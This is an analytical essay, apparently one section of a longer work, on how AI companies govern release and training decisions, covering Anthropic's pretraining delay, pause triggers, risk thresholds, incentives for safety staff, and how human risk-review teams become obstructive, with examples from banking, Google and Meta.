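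During the delay, Anthropic continued smaller research projects, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and planned to move over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report. If the company is not satisfied with its progress in January, it will extend the delay. The restart therefore depends on progress as well as the date, but Anthropic alone decides whether that progress is enough.

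Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, but it also provides the best evidence that the schedule changed. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to better protect its models' weights (the numbers they learn in training) against theft. Because a false statement there could have brought legal penalties, the prospectus supports both the delay and one of the two reasons Amodei later gave for it, the need for better security.

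Anthropic also introduced a waiting period, which Amodei described as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. The wait gives researchers time to study a new model before they use it to help build the next one.

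A strength of this rule is that the hold starts without anyone having to decide on it. But it also ends automatically after 14 days, so capability research can begin even if the safety researchers have not finished, unless someone orders another stop. Anthropic could require a short written finding before the hold ends, so that the company would have to learn something from the wait.

The exemption for safety work makes sense but is hard to enforce, because a study of how models follow instructions, for example, might improve both safety and performance. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and has not committed to publishing a record of which projects used the model. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait for 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to extend the period. Under such a law, an outside agency could check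 what companies count as safety work, and a company that waited would fall less far behind its rivals.

### Fixed triggers and discretion

Anthropic's delay was voluntary. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company had committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026 with version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

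Anthropic mainly argued that pausing while others continued might not make anyone safer. It said that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that those that paused would lose influence and the chance to study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that tests had not produced the clear results its earlier policy relied on, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without government help.

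Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm. A fixed, written threshold also helps safety researchers inside a company, because they only have to show that a model crossed it, rather than persuade the chief executive that the model justifies an expensive stop.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is strong if a pause doesn't change what they do. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices spread because job candidates and customers reward them, which leads other companies to copy them. If he is right, a unilateral pause might also put pressure on rivals. The effect would have to be large to make up for a long delay, and so far there is little evidence either way. OpenAI published its own call for common limits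 within hours of Amodei's essay, but it had paused training two months earlier for its own reasons.

The November delay shows that a company can stop without a trigger. It may also show that companies find this easiest when their rivals are behind. OpenAI had already lost time to its own pauses, and thezvi thought in September that Anthropic had a clear lead in the most capable models. A company in that position loses less by stopping than one that is falling behind. Anthropic's decision earlier in the year to hold back its Mythos model may be better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said that the company probably gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so. Neither case shows what Anthropic would do with no lead to give up, which is when the old pledge would have mattered most.

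Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain how he would recognise this. The promise leaves the same people to judge the evidence, set the threshold and make the decision, and they would have to conclude that their company's main activity was too dangerous to continue.

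Companies have to choose fixed triggers before they know much about future models, and a poor measure can stop safe work or miss dangerous work. In its November statement, OpenAI suggested basing common thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A much more capable model could therefore fail to set off a trigger based on perplexity alone.

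A trigger may also put pressure on the people who interpret the tests. If a worrying result means stopping for months, managers have a reason to look for flaws in the test. Giving managers discretion over the response reduces this pressure, because a worrying result no longer forces a stop, but it also lets them accept the result and continue anyway.

The best choice probably depends on how long the stop lasts. Short, reversible stops can be automatic, as with OpenAI's 30-minute rule, because a false alarm wastes little. A stop of several months is expensive enough to need judgement, but the company can still decide in advance who judges, what evidence they need and who has the burden of proof.

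A company also needs a rule for changing its safety policy. Anthropic could rewrite the policy containing its pause pledge, so it did not need to grant itself a waiver. A company could require any loosening to wait six months, or apply it only to models whose training has not started. Its leaders could still abandon a promise they had come to think was mistaken, but not to get a particular model past an objection.

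## Who answers for the cost of delay

A company can settle in advance who may stop a model and who may restart it, but those people still have to judge how much risk is too much. Let C be the cost of a wrongful hold and L the cost of a wrongful release. If p is the probability that a model would cause serious harm, releasing it has an expected cost of p × L, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Releasing costs less when p × L < (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

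p < C / (C + L).

If C is 1 and L is 99, the company should release the model when the risk is below 1%. The Challenger example gave the same threshold using only the ratio of C to L. Keeping them separate shows what happens when someone bears only part of C or L.

Suppose the head of safety feels all of L but only a tenth of C, because nobody blames her for lost revenue. Her threshold is 0.1 / (0.1 + 99), or about 0.1%. The head of product feels all of C but only a tenth of L, so his threshold is 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%. They could agree that a model has a 3% chance of causing serious harm and still disagree about releasing it, even if both are careful and honest.

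| Who decides | Cost of a wrongful hold, as felt | Cost of a wrongful release, as felt | Highest risk they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who feels both costs in full | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A head of safety who feels a tenth of the cost of delay | 0.1 | 99 | 0.1% |
| A head of product who feels a tenth of the harm | 1 | 9.9 | 9.2% |
| A chief executive who feels a fifth of the harm | 1 | 19.8 | 4.8% |
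| Someone who feels a tenth of each | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |

The last row shows that a decision-maker can use the right threshold without feeling either cost in full, as long as they feel the same share of each. But someone who feels very little of either may not study the case carefully. The chief executive feels the two costs more equally than the head of product does, but still accepts too much risk because much of the harm falls outside the company.

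The two biases are equally large, but the head of product's worst mistake does more damage than the head of safety's. At worst, the head of safety holds a model with a risk just above 0.1%, which leaves the company and the public 0.9 worse off than releasing it would. The head of product might release a model with a risk just below 9.2%, which leaves them 8.2 worse off than holding it would. The head of safety's mistakes could still do more damage in total if far more models fall into the range where she errs.

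C is also hard to estimate. It includes lost revenue, idle staff and the benefits users would have had from the model. The company also has to pay some bills whether or not it releases anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years.

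Most holds delay a release rather than cancel it. A delay that costs D and removes a fraction d of the risk is worthwhile if p × d × L is greater than D. If two more weeks of work cost 0.05 and halve the risk, they are worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 0.1%. A head of safety with a threshold of 0.1% would therefore be wrong to cancel the release but might be right to ask for two more weeks. She should have to explain what the time will achieve, because a delay that changes neither the model nor the decision has a cost and no benefit.

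### Sharing responsibility for delivery

The company could correct the head of safety's threshold by making her answer for delay as well as harm. It could include the release date in her annual goals or charge part of the cost of each hold to her budget. She would then have a reason to look for ways to reduce a risk with less delay, such as releasing the model to fewer customers, and she could settle more disputes with the head of product before they reached the chief executive.

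The main objection is capture, in which a reviewer gradually adopts the aims of the people she reviews. She would feel deadline pressure every week, while the harm would remain improbable and distant. If she gave full weight to C but only a tenth of the weight to L, her threshold would rise to 9%, and she would decide much as the head of product does. Lawrence Mulloy, who repeatedly waived the launch constraint on NASA's boosters, was also responsible for getting them ready on time. Capture is also hard for senior managers to notice, because it looks like good cooperation.

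A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. The head of safety can reasonably answer for delays caused by slow reviewers, including whether her team replied promptly and asked for evidence early enough. Making her answer for delays that arise because the reviewers found something wrong would penalise her for doing her job. Even the narrower duty might encourage quick, superficial reviews, so someone would have to check a sample of them.

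### Opposing advocates

The company could instead keep the head of safety focused only on safety, let the head of product argue for release, and give the decision to someone above both. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) make an economic case for this arrangement, based on how much effort people put into finding evidence.

Their model fits a company that plans a limited release of an AI system. Strong evidence of danger would justify holding the system back, and strong evidence that it is safe and useful would justify a wide release. If the company finds both kinds of evidence or neither, the limited release remains the best choice. The company can ask one impartial investigator to look for both kinds, or assign each to a separate advocate. It cannot see how hard anyone looks, so it can reward people only according to the final decision.

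An impartial investigator is hard to reward. If the company goes ahead with the limited release, he may have found strong evidence on both sides or he may have done nothing. A bonus for that outcome could reward him for doing nothing, so the company has to limit the bonus to cases where its decision changes. But once he has found evidence of danger, evidence for a wide release would cancel it out and lose him the bonus. An advocate doesn't have this conflict, because more evidence for her side always helps her.

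An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose each search takes effort worth 1 and succeeds 30% of the time, and the investigator has to choose at the start whether to make one search or both. One search gives him a 30% chance of a bonus. If he makes both, he gets the bonus only when exactly one succeeds, which happens 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 8.3 (1 divided by 0.12) to make it worth his effort, and the company pays 3.5 on average. Each advocate wins 21% of the time, when her own search succeeds and the other fails. A bonus of 4.8 is enough for her, and the company pays the two advocates a total of 2 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, a second search would not improve the investigator's chances, and no bonus of this kind would persuade him to make it.

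*Advocates* assumes that pay depends on the decision. A later theoretical paper, *Partisan Advocates*, also considers contracts that pay for the information itself and finds that partisan experts cost less to hire than impartial ones. Neither paper shows that safety researchers respond to bonuses this way, and many probably care more about the danger than the money.

Opposing advocates also need similar access to evidence, and the contest works best if both sides can see every test result. In an AI company, the research and product teams usually have the test logs and most of the computing power. If they know about a failed test and the safety team does not, the chief executive will hear a strong case for release and a weak one against it.

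The usual objection is that the chief executive has to settle every dispute. If a company makes 40 release decisions a month, and the risk in a quarter of them falls between 0.1% and 9%, the two sides will disagree about ten of them. A busy chief executive may start accepting the view of whichever side they trust more, which would give that side the real authority. The head of safety also loses nothing by escalating a minor concern, and if she does so often, her serious warnings may sound routine.

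The chief executive could reduce the number of disputes by treating each decision as a precedent for similar cases, and could also require each side to put numbers on its argument. If the two sides agree on C and L but disagree about p, they need better evidence. More testing will not settle the dispute if they already agree on p.

The better arrangement probably depends on the decision. Sharing responsibility suits frequent changes that the company can easily reverse, since a reviewer who sided too readily with the product team would do limited damage and constant escalation would take too much time. Opposing advocates suit the few decisions that could cause severe harm, which justify the chief executive's time. A company could use both, preferably with different staff, because it is hard for someone who shares a team's deadlines to argue against its releases.

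### A budget for failure

At Google, product developers add features and site reliability engineers keep the online services running. The two groups settle many routine disputes with a rule they agree on beforehand. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the company largely judges developers by how quickly they release new code and reliability engineers by how reliable the service is. Without a rule, the balance between speed and reliability may depend on who negotiates better.

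Product managers set a target for how much of the time a service must work, and an automatic system measures how much it does. The failures the target allows are the service's error budget. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) converts a target of 99.9% into 43.2 minutes of failure a month, which is 0.1% of 30 days. Developers can launch new features only until they have used up the budget.

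The rule makes each side share some of the other's problems. Developers who have nearly used up their budget ask for more testing themselves, because another failure would block their next launch. Reliability engineers have less reason to resist a launch while plenty of the budget is left. In *Tenets of SRE*, Treynor Sloss (2017) writes that the engineers' goal is no longer zero outages, and that both groups now treat an outage as an expected part of innovation.

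Google notes that the rule works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, describes a sample policy under which a team that overspends its budget over four weeks halts all releases except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer, so the rule reduces escalation but does not end it. Google (2018) describes a freeze on new features as a last resort.

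A team that keeps running out of budget may also ask for a looser target. This can be a way to escape the rule, but sometimes the target is too strict. In one of Google's examples, a service earns $1 million, and raising its reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900. If the improvement costs more than that, it isn't worth making. The same comparison for a dangerous AI model would require putting a price on deaths and on harm to outsiders, which sales figures don't provide.

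Error budgets suit failures that happen often, show up quickly and do limited damage. Suppose a company wants no more than one release in 1,000 to cause a catastrophe. Even if every release carried the same risk, it would need about 3,000 releases in a row without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that it had met this target. At ten releases a year, that would take 300 years. Until a catastrophe happened, the budget would look unspent however reckless the company was, and a single catastrophe would then use up 100 years' budget. Treynor Sloss accepts that some products, such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, need a 100% reliability target.

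AI companies also have small, frequent failures that would fit an error budget better. A company whose coding agents carry out a million tasks a month could allow 100 unauthorised actions in that time, and stop giving the agents new permissions if they exceed that number. The count would depend on what the company's monitoring detects and on whether staff classify incidents honestly. A low count would not prove that a catastrophe is unlikely, because rare, serious failures may have different causes from common, minor ones.

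A company could also apply the idea to delay. It might let the head of safety impose up to 20 working days of holds each quarter on her own authority, and require the chief executive's agreement for any more. She would then have a reason to save the days for the models that worry her most. Once the days run out, any further dispute should go to the chief executive rather than end in automatic release, because a serious danger could appear in the last week of the quarter.

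### Judging the decision or the result

After a release or a hold, a board has to judge whether the people responsible decided well. Judging by the result is often misleading when the harm is rare. A manager who releases a model with a 5% chance of causing serious harm has made a bad decision if the threshold is 1%, but 19 times out of 20 no serious harm occurs and the decision looks right. A hold is even harder to judge, because nobody learns what the model would have done if released.

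Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviews to judge how decisions were made rather than their outcomes. Reviewers would check whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. If reviews judge outcomes instead, they warn, decision-makers may behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients.

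*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify themselves. People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they knew beforehand that they would answer to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and whose views they did not know. A chief executive who has told everyone that she wants to release the model is not such an audience, because her staff already know her view.

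Much of the early laboratory research supported judging people by their process rather than their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), a later review, describes experiments in which people who had to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities better and were less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action. But most of these experiments did not tell participants what the evaluators considered a good process, so they had to think for themselves. Employees usually know the approved procedure, and Patil and colleagues warn that they may follow it mechanically and then use it to excuse a poor result.

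Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,800 people and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They randomly assigned participants to be judged on accuracy, on the quality of their reasoning, or on both. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, the combined forecasts of the accuracy group scored 0.28, those of the mixed group 0.30 and those of the reasoning group 0.33. However, the reasoning group's explanations were more useful to other forecasters.

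Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant overall difference between judging people on outcomes and judging them on process. Judging outcomes worked better for complex tasks, and judging process for simple ones. These averages deserve little weight because the results varied greatly even among similar tasks. The paper's participant counts for each experiment also do not add up to its stated total.

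A different experiment is closer to the position of a head of product, who can gain from a risk that others bear. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* reports that Pitesa and Thau asked people to make simulated investments on behalf of someone else. Compared with participants who had to explain how they made the decision, those who had to justify the expected outcome more often made risky choices that would probably profit themselves at the other person's expense.

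The tournament supports judging people by results when the results arrive often enough to separate skill from luck. Many of a safety team's predictions meet this condition, though predictions of catastrophe do not. For example, before a release, reviewers could estimate the probability that outside testers will get past a safeguard within 30 days. On the tournament's scale, where lower is better, a reviewer who says 80% scores 0.08 if the testers succeed and 1.28 if they fail. After a few dozen such predictions, the company would know whose estimates to trust. It could then judge the decision to release or hold by its process, including whether the decision-maker used those estimates.

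No experiment has tested this combination on decisions about dangerous AI models. The US National Academies recommended controlled field trials of new accountability rules for intelligence analysts, who also have to judge rare events. An AI company could run such a trial on routine reviews by randomly assigning reviewers to be judged by results or by process.

### Naming the person responsible

A board also has to know whose decision it is judging. In the 2013 report that criticised the three lines model, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed making senior bankers personally responsible for particular parts of their bank. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, and has applied to banks since March 2016, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification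 Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes the regime as a marked shift from collective to individual responsibility.

Regulators must approve senior managers, including the chief risk officer, before they start, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, but they have to prove that failure. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped the idea before the regime began.

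The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of UK banks, evaluated the regime in December 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered only 120 firms, fewer than 10% of those affected. Firms may also hesitate to criticise a regime when their supervisor asks about it. Even if they answered honestly, a reported change in behaviour does not show that banks lost less money or treated customers better.

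Other evidence is mixed. A survey by the industry body UK Finance found that senior managers clearly understood what they might have to answer for, but some respondents said the regime was too complex and led people to concentrate on recording decisions instead of improving the firm's culture. Maxwell (2020) reports in *UK banks, insurers, fear senior manager regime inhibits diverse hiring* that firms worry the regime leads them to keep promoting similar candidates. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the regulator sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision and acknowledges that enforcement cases take a long time. Managers may therefore respond more to regular conversations with supervisors than to the remote chance of a penalty.

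The UK is now simplifying the regime. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government and regulators want to halve its overall burden while keeping individual accountability. The first rules changed in April 2026, and further changes need legislation.

A similar rule could change decisions at an AI company, depending on whom it names. If personal responsibility made the head of product feel half of L instead of a tenth, his threshold would fall from about 9% to 2%. The head of safety already feels too little of C, so making her fear a wrongful release more would not help. Bank regulators rarely penalise a manager for refusing a sound loan, and an AI company could not expect a regulator to correct its wrongful holds either. The board would have to correct them itself, for example by asking the final decision-maker to explain each quarter what the company's holds cost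 and what they achieved.

### Salaries and bonuses

Personal responsibility has less effect if a manager's pay rewards the opposite behaviour. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a bonus for the measurable one draws effort away from the rest. The employer may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though it could reward some of the work directly. Splitting the tasks into different jobs may also help, because a bonus in one job then does not distort the other.

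Suppose a safety reviewer can complete a routine review in 2 hours or spend 20 hours investigating a strange test result. The company can count completed reviews but cannot easily tell whether the investigation was thorough. If it pays a $100 bonus for each review, the investigation costs the reviewer $1,000 in lost bonuses. If it instead paid her for each danger she reported, she could report trivial ones.

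A fixed salary removes both temptations but does not motivate the head of safety to work hard. The company has to rely on her professional pride, conscience and hope of promotion, and promotion may depend on the people whose AI models she reviews. The incentive model also gives a reason for caution about making her share responsibility for delivery. Missed dates are easier to measure than avoided catastrophes, so if her bonus depended on both, she would probably focus more on meeting the date.

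The same reasoning applies to the head of product, who has to avoid harm as well as launch models. If he earns a large bonus for each launch, giving the safety team fixed salaries doesn't remove the strongest pressure to launch. The company could reduce his bonus, or delay it for several years and cancel it if the model causes serious harm in the meantime.

Bank regulators have adopted both ideas. In 2009, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, said that banks should pay risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and defer a substantial part of senior executives' bonuses for at least three years. European Union law requires banks to base control staff's variable pay on how well they meet the objectives of their own function. The fixed salaries of the risk managers in Berg's mortgage study served the same purpose.

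These rules would protect AI safety staff less well. A large bank has many businesses, so the officer who reviews its mortgages can receive a bonus that depends mostly on the other businesses. An AI company may earn most of its money from one family of models. If its safety staff receive a bonus based on company-wide performance, their pay depends on the models they review, even if the company never links the bonus to a particular release.

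### Shares in the company

Shares create the same problem on a larger scale, particularly when a company goes public. Suppose a head of safety owns shares worth $5 million, and expects a two-month hold to lower their price by 4% and a serious accident to halve it. A wrongful hold would cost her $200,000 and a wrongful release $2.5 million. If she thought only about her shares, she would release any model with a risk below 7.4%, far above the 1% threshold that was right for society in the earlier example.

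A company's share price understates the harm from an accident because it reflects only what the company loses. Once an accident is bad enough to make the shares worthless, shareholders lose nothing more from a worse one. A small shareholding might still improve the decisions of a head of safety who otherwise bears almost none of the cost of delay, although a delay will not necessarily lower the share price.

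A stock market listing makes the timing of a hold more important. Employees of a private company usually have few chances to sell their shares, so they have to care about its longer-term prospects. After a listing, they typically have to wait several months to sell. A hold just before that period ends could cost safety staff money immediately, while harm from a release might emerge only after they have sold. A listed company might also share test results with fewer people because news of an unannounced hold could move the share price and lead to insider trading.

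A company could pay its risk staff partly in units of a diversified fund instead of its own shares, and let those who join from other teams exchange their existing shares for fund units. Without that exchange, someone who has worked there for years could have most of their wealth in the company, and changing their pay would have little effect on their incentives. Alternatively, the company could require risk staff to keep their shares for several years after each major decision. They would then lose money if harm emerged later and lowered the share price, but they would have no financial reason to consider harm to outsiders that did not affect the company.

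Either arrangement could make it harder to recruit good reviewers. A researcher who expects the company's shares to double may refuse to exchange them for a fund, and the company would have to offer more money or accept less capable candidates. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether such a policy worked, because US rules require listed companies to disclose the shareholdings of directors and top executives, but not those of most safety staff. A board can ask what shares a person holds before it relies on their recommendation to release a model.

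## How risk teams become obstructive

Paying a safety reviewer a fixed salary, and fund units instead of company shares, would remove her financial reasons to approve a bad release, but she would still worry about being blamed for one. If that worry shapes enough of her team's decisions, the team can gradually become obstructive, holding up or burdening work more than the risk justifies. This can happen without anyone intending it, through steps that each seem reasonable to the people taking them.

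### Blame for approvals

A harmful approval usually has identifiable victims and a record of who approved it and when. In June 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after inhaling a drug in an asthma study that Johns Hopkins University's ethics board had approved. The next month, federal regulators suspended almost all federally funded research on people at the university. If the board had instead delayed a useful treatment by a year, the patients who went without it would probably never have known, and no regulator would have stepped in.

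The head of safety in the earlier example gave delay too little weight, but she believed she was right to hold the model. A defensive decision is less innocent, because the person believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another to protect themselves. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. The average answer was 2.5. About 80% of the managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half had been defensive.

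These figures depend on managers' own reports and may be too low. Each manager had to pass the invitation to their subordinates, and those who expected embarrassing answers may not have. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their team tried to learn from errors instead of looking for someone to blame, but the correlation was moderate (−0.31) and does not establish the cause.

A later experiment gives some causal evidence. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organisation hypothetical scenarios. The managers chose defensively more often in scenarios where it was unsafe to admit mistakes in the team and the leader was not open and sincere. The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, though they call this a first estimate and it covers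 only one organisation.

Few of these managers were risk reviewers, and defensive decisions are not always refusals. Of the examples the German managers gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict and 19% about giving in to pressure from superiors. A safety reviewer whose boss badly wants a launch may protect herself by approving it. Fear of blame therefore leads to obstruction only where people blame reviewers more for bad releases than for delays.

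A safety reviewer can protect herself without refusing anything. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of US doctors reported practising defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary scans. A reviewer can similarly ask for another test that she does not expect to change her mind. She can also leave a request unanswered, so there is no decision for anyone to criticise. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, include doing nothing among the ways officials protect themselves.

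### Requirements that nobody removes

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice. The safety team then adds a medical test to every review, including reviews of a tool that only sharpens photographs. Dropping the test for that tool would save an engineer a day, but the test stays because someone would have to sign off on the change and might have to explain it after the next incident.

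People overlook the option of removing things even when they have no reason to fear blame. Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021), in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, asked participants to stabilise a Lego structure and charged them ten cents for each brick they added. Only 41% found the best solution, which was to remove a brick, but 61% did when the instructions mentioned that removing bricks was free. In the same paper, only 11% of the suggestions that staff and others had sent to a new university president involved removing an existing rule, practice or programme. Stabilising Lego is very different from AI safety work, but the reminder had a large effect, so it may help to make someone responsible for asking which requirements the company could drop.

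Research ethics boards give a better idea of what happens when reviewers apply requirements without much regard to risk. In the United States, these boards must approve most federally funded studies on people. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) described trying to run one observational study at 43 clinics for military veterans. They had designed it to qualify for a quick review, but 31 boards insisted on a full one. Ten gave it a quick review, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. Twenty-three wanted sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

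*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found a similar pattern more widely. Across 43 empirical studies, US institutional review boards differed in how they interpreted the regulations, how long they took and what they decided.

Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 board leaders, staff and members for *The Myth of Community Differences as the Cause of Variations Among IRBs*, and many defended the differences between boards as a reflection of local values. Klitzman thought that members' personalities and the histories of their institutions explained more, and local values do seem unlikely to account for 23 irrelevant consent sections. Boards can also reply that researchers cause delays by submitting incomplete applications, which is plausible but does not explain why the same study got such different answers.

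Their best reply is that nobody has weighed these burdens against the benefits. Abbott and Grady found no study that measured how well boards protected participants. Inconsistent boards can also be too lenient, as when one gave the study at the veterans' clinics an exemption it did not qualify for. There is good evidence that ethics review is often slow and inconsistent, but much weaker evidence that it is too strict overall.

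### Queues and workarounds

Extra requirements lengthen the wait for a decision by much more than they lengthen the review itself. Suppose a safety team works a 40-hour week, handles one proposal at a time and takes an hour over each on average, so that it can review 40 a week. In the simplest queueing model, in which proposals arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average time in weeks from submission to decision is

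1 / (reviews the team can complete per week − proposals it receives per week).

If the team receives 36 proposals a week, a decision takes 10 working hours on average. If new requirements add five minutes to each review, the team can complete only 36.9 reviews a week, and the average decision takes 43 working hours. Product teams would then wait about a week instead of a day, though the reviewers might hardly notice the extra five minutes. With another two minutes per review, the team could no longer keep up and the queue would grow without limit.

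*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) argues that employees comply with computer security rules up to a certain point and then stop, so a company should use this limited willingness on the rules that matter most. The paper draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow such rules. They weighed the burdens and benefits of complying for themselves, as well as what they thought it did for the company. The sample is small, but if the argument is right, a pointless requirement wastes time and also makes staff less willing to follow useful ones. For example, an engineer who has spent a day running an irrelevant medical test on her model may then skip a security check it needs.

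Larger studies by the same research group at University College London support part of this account. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) drew on interviews with 126 employees and a survey of 1,256, and found that people broke security rules mainly because the rules conflicted with productive work. Frustrated employees also turned against the staff who enforced the rules, and doubted or ignored what those staff told them.

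People who break a rule may still care about its purpose. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational company and found that employees who cared about security, but thought they could not follow the official policy, devised their own measures. Security staff and senior managers usually did not know about these measures, which could be less safe than the employees believed. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend learning from these workarounds, because they show where the official rules do not fit the work. At an AI company, a workaround might be describing a new model as a minor update, or testing it under the name of a project that already has approval.

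Workarounds can make reviewers more suspicious. Suppose 5 of every 100 projects are dangerous, and staff stop submitting 50 of the harmless ones. The safety team now sees 5 dangerous projects in 50, so danger seems twice as common although the company's work has not changed. The team may also discover a few of the missing projects and reasonably conclude that it cannot trust the staff. Either way, it has a reason to add requirements, which lengthen the queue again. But if the dangerous projects go unsubmitted instead, reviewers may relax while the company becomes less safe.

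None of these studies followed the whole cycle in one organisation, and the evidence for each link comes from a different setting. A company could also break the cycle at any point, for instance by hiring more reviewers when the queue starts to grow.

### Meta's product reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, decided that its own reviews had become too cautious, though it had good reason to be careful. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case over breaches of an earlier privacy agreement. The settlement also required stricter privacy controls and independent audits every other year until 2039, according to the Radical Compliance blog post *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

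Early in 2025, a Meta memo said that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches and that the company would review earlier decisions, because some practices had become "risk-averse", according to the financial news site TipRanks, which summarised a report by The Information. In May, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published by the US broadcaster NPR, reported that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments.

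Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach users. Under the new one, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements the team has to meet. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

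Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, said the change would simplify decisions. The company told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human experts for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, agreed that a company needed more automation to be both fast and careful, but she wanted people to check the system.

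Other current and former employees objected. A former executive expected risks to rise if Meta launched more with less scrutiny. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger thought reviews could be more efficient, but said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

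Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview reported by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people would write rules in advance, and the system would apply them and refer any issue they did not cover to people. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the two accounts differ more about what to call the process than about how it works.

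The more important question is who decides that a project is routine. Sherman's safeguard works only if the system has enough information to detect an unusual case, and most of that information comes from a product team that wants to launch. The team could adjust what it submits to get approval, much as the bank loan officers re-entered figures until a loan passed.

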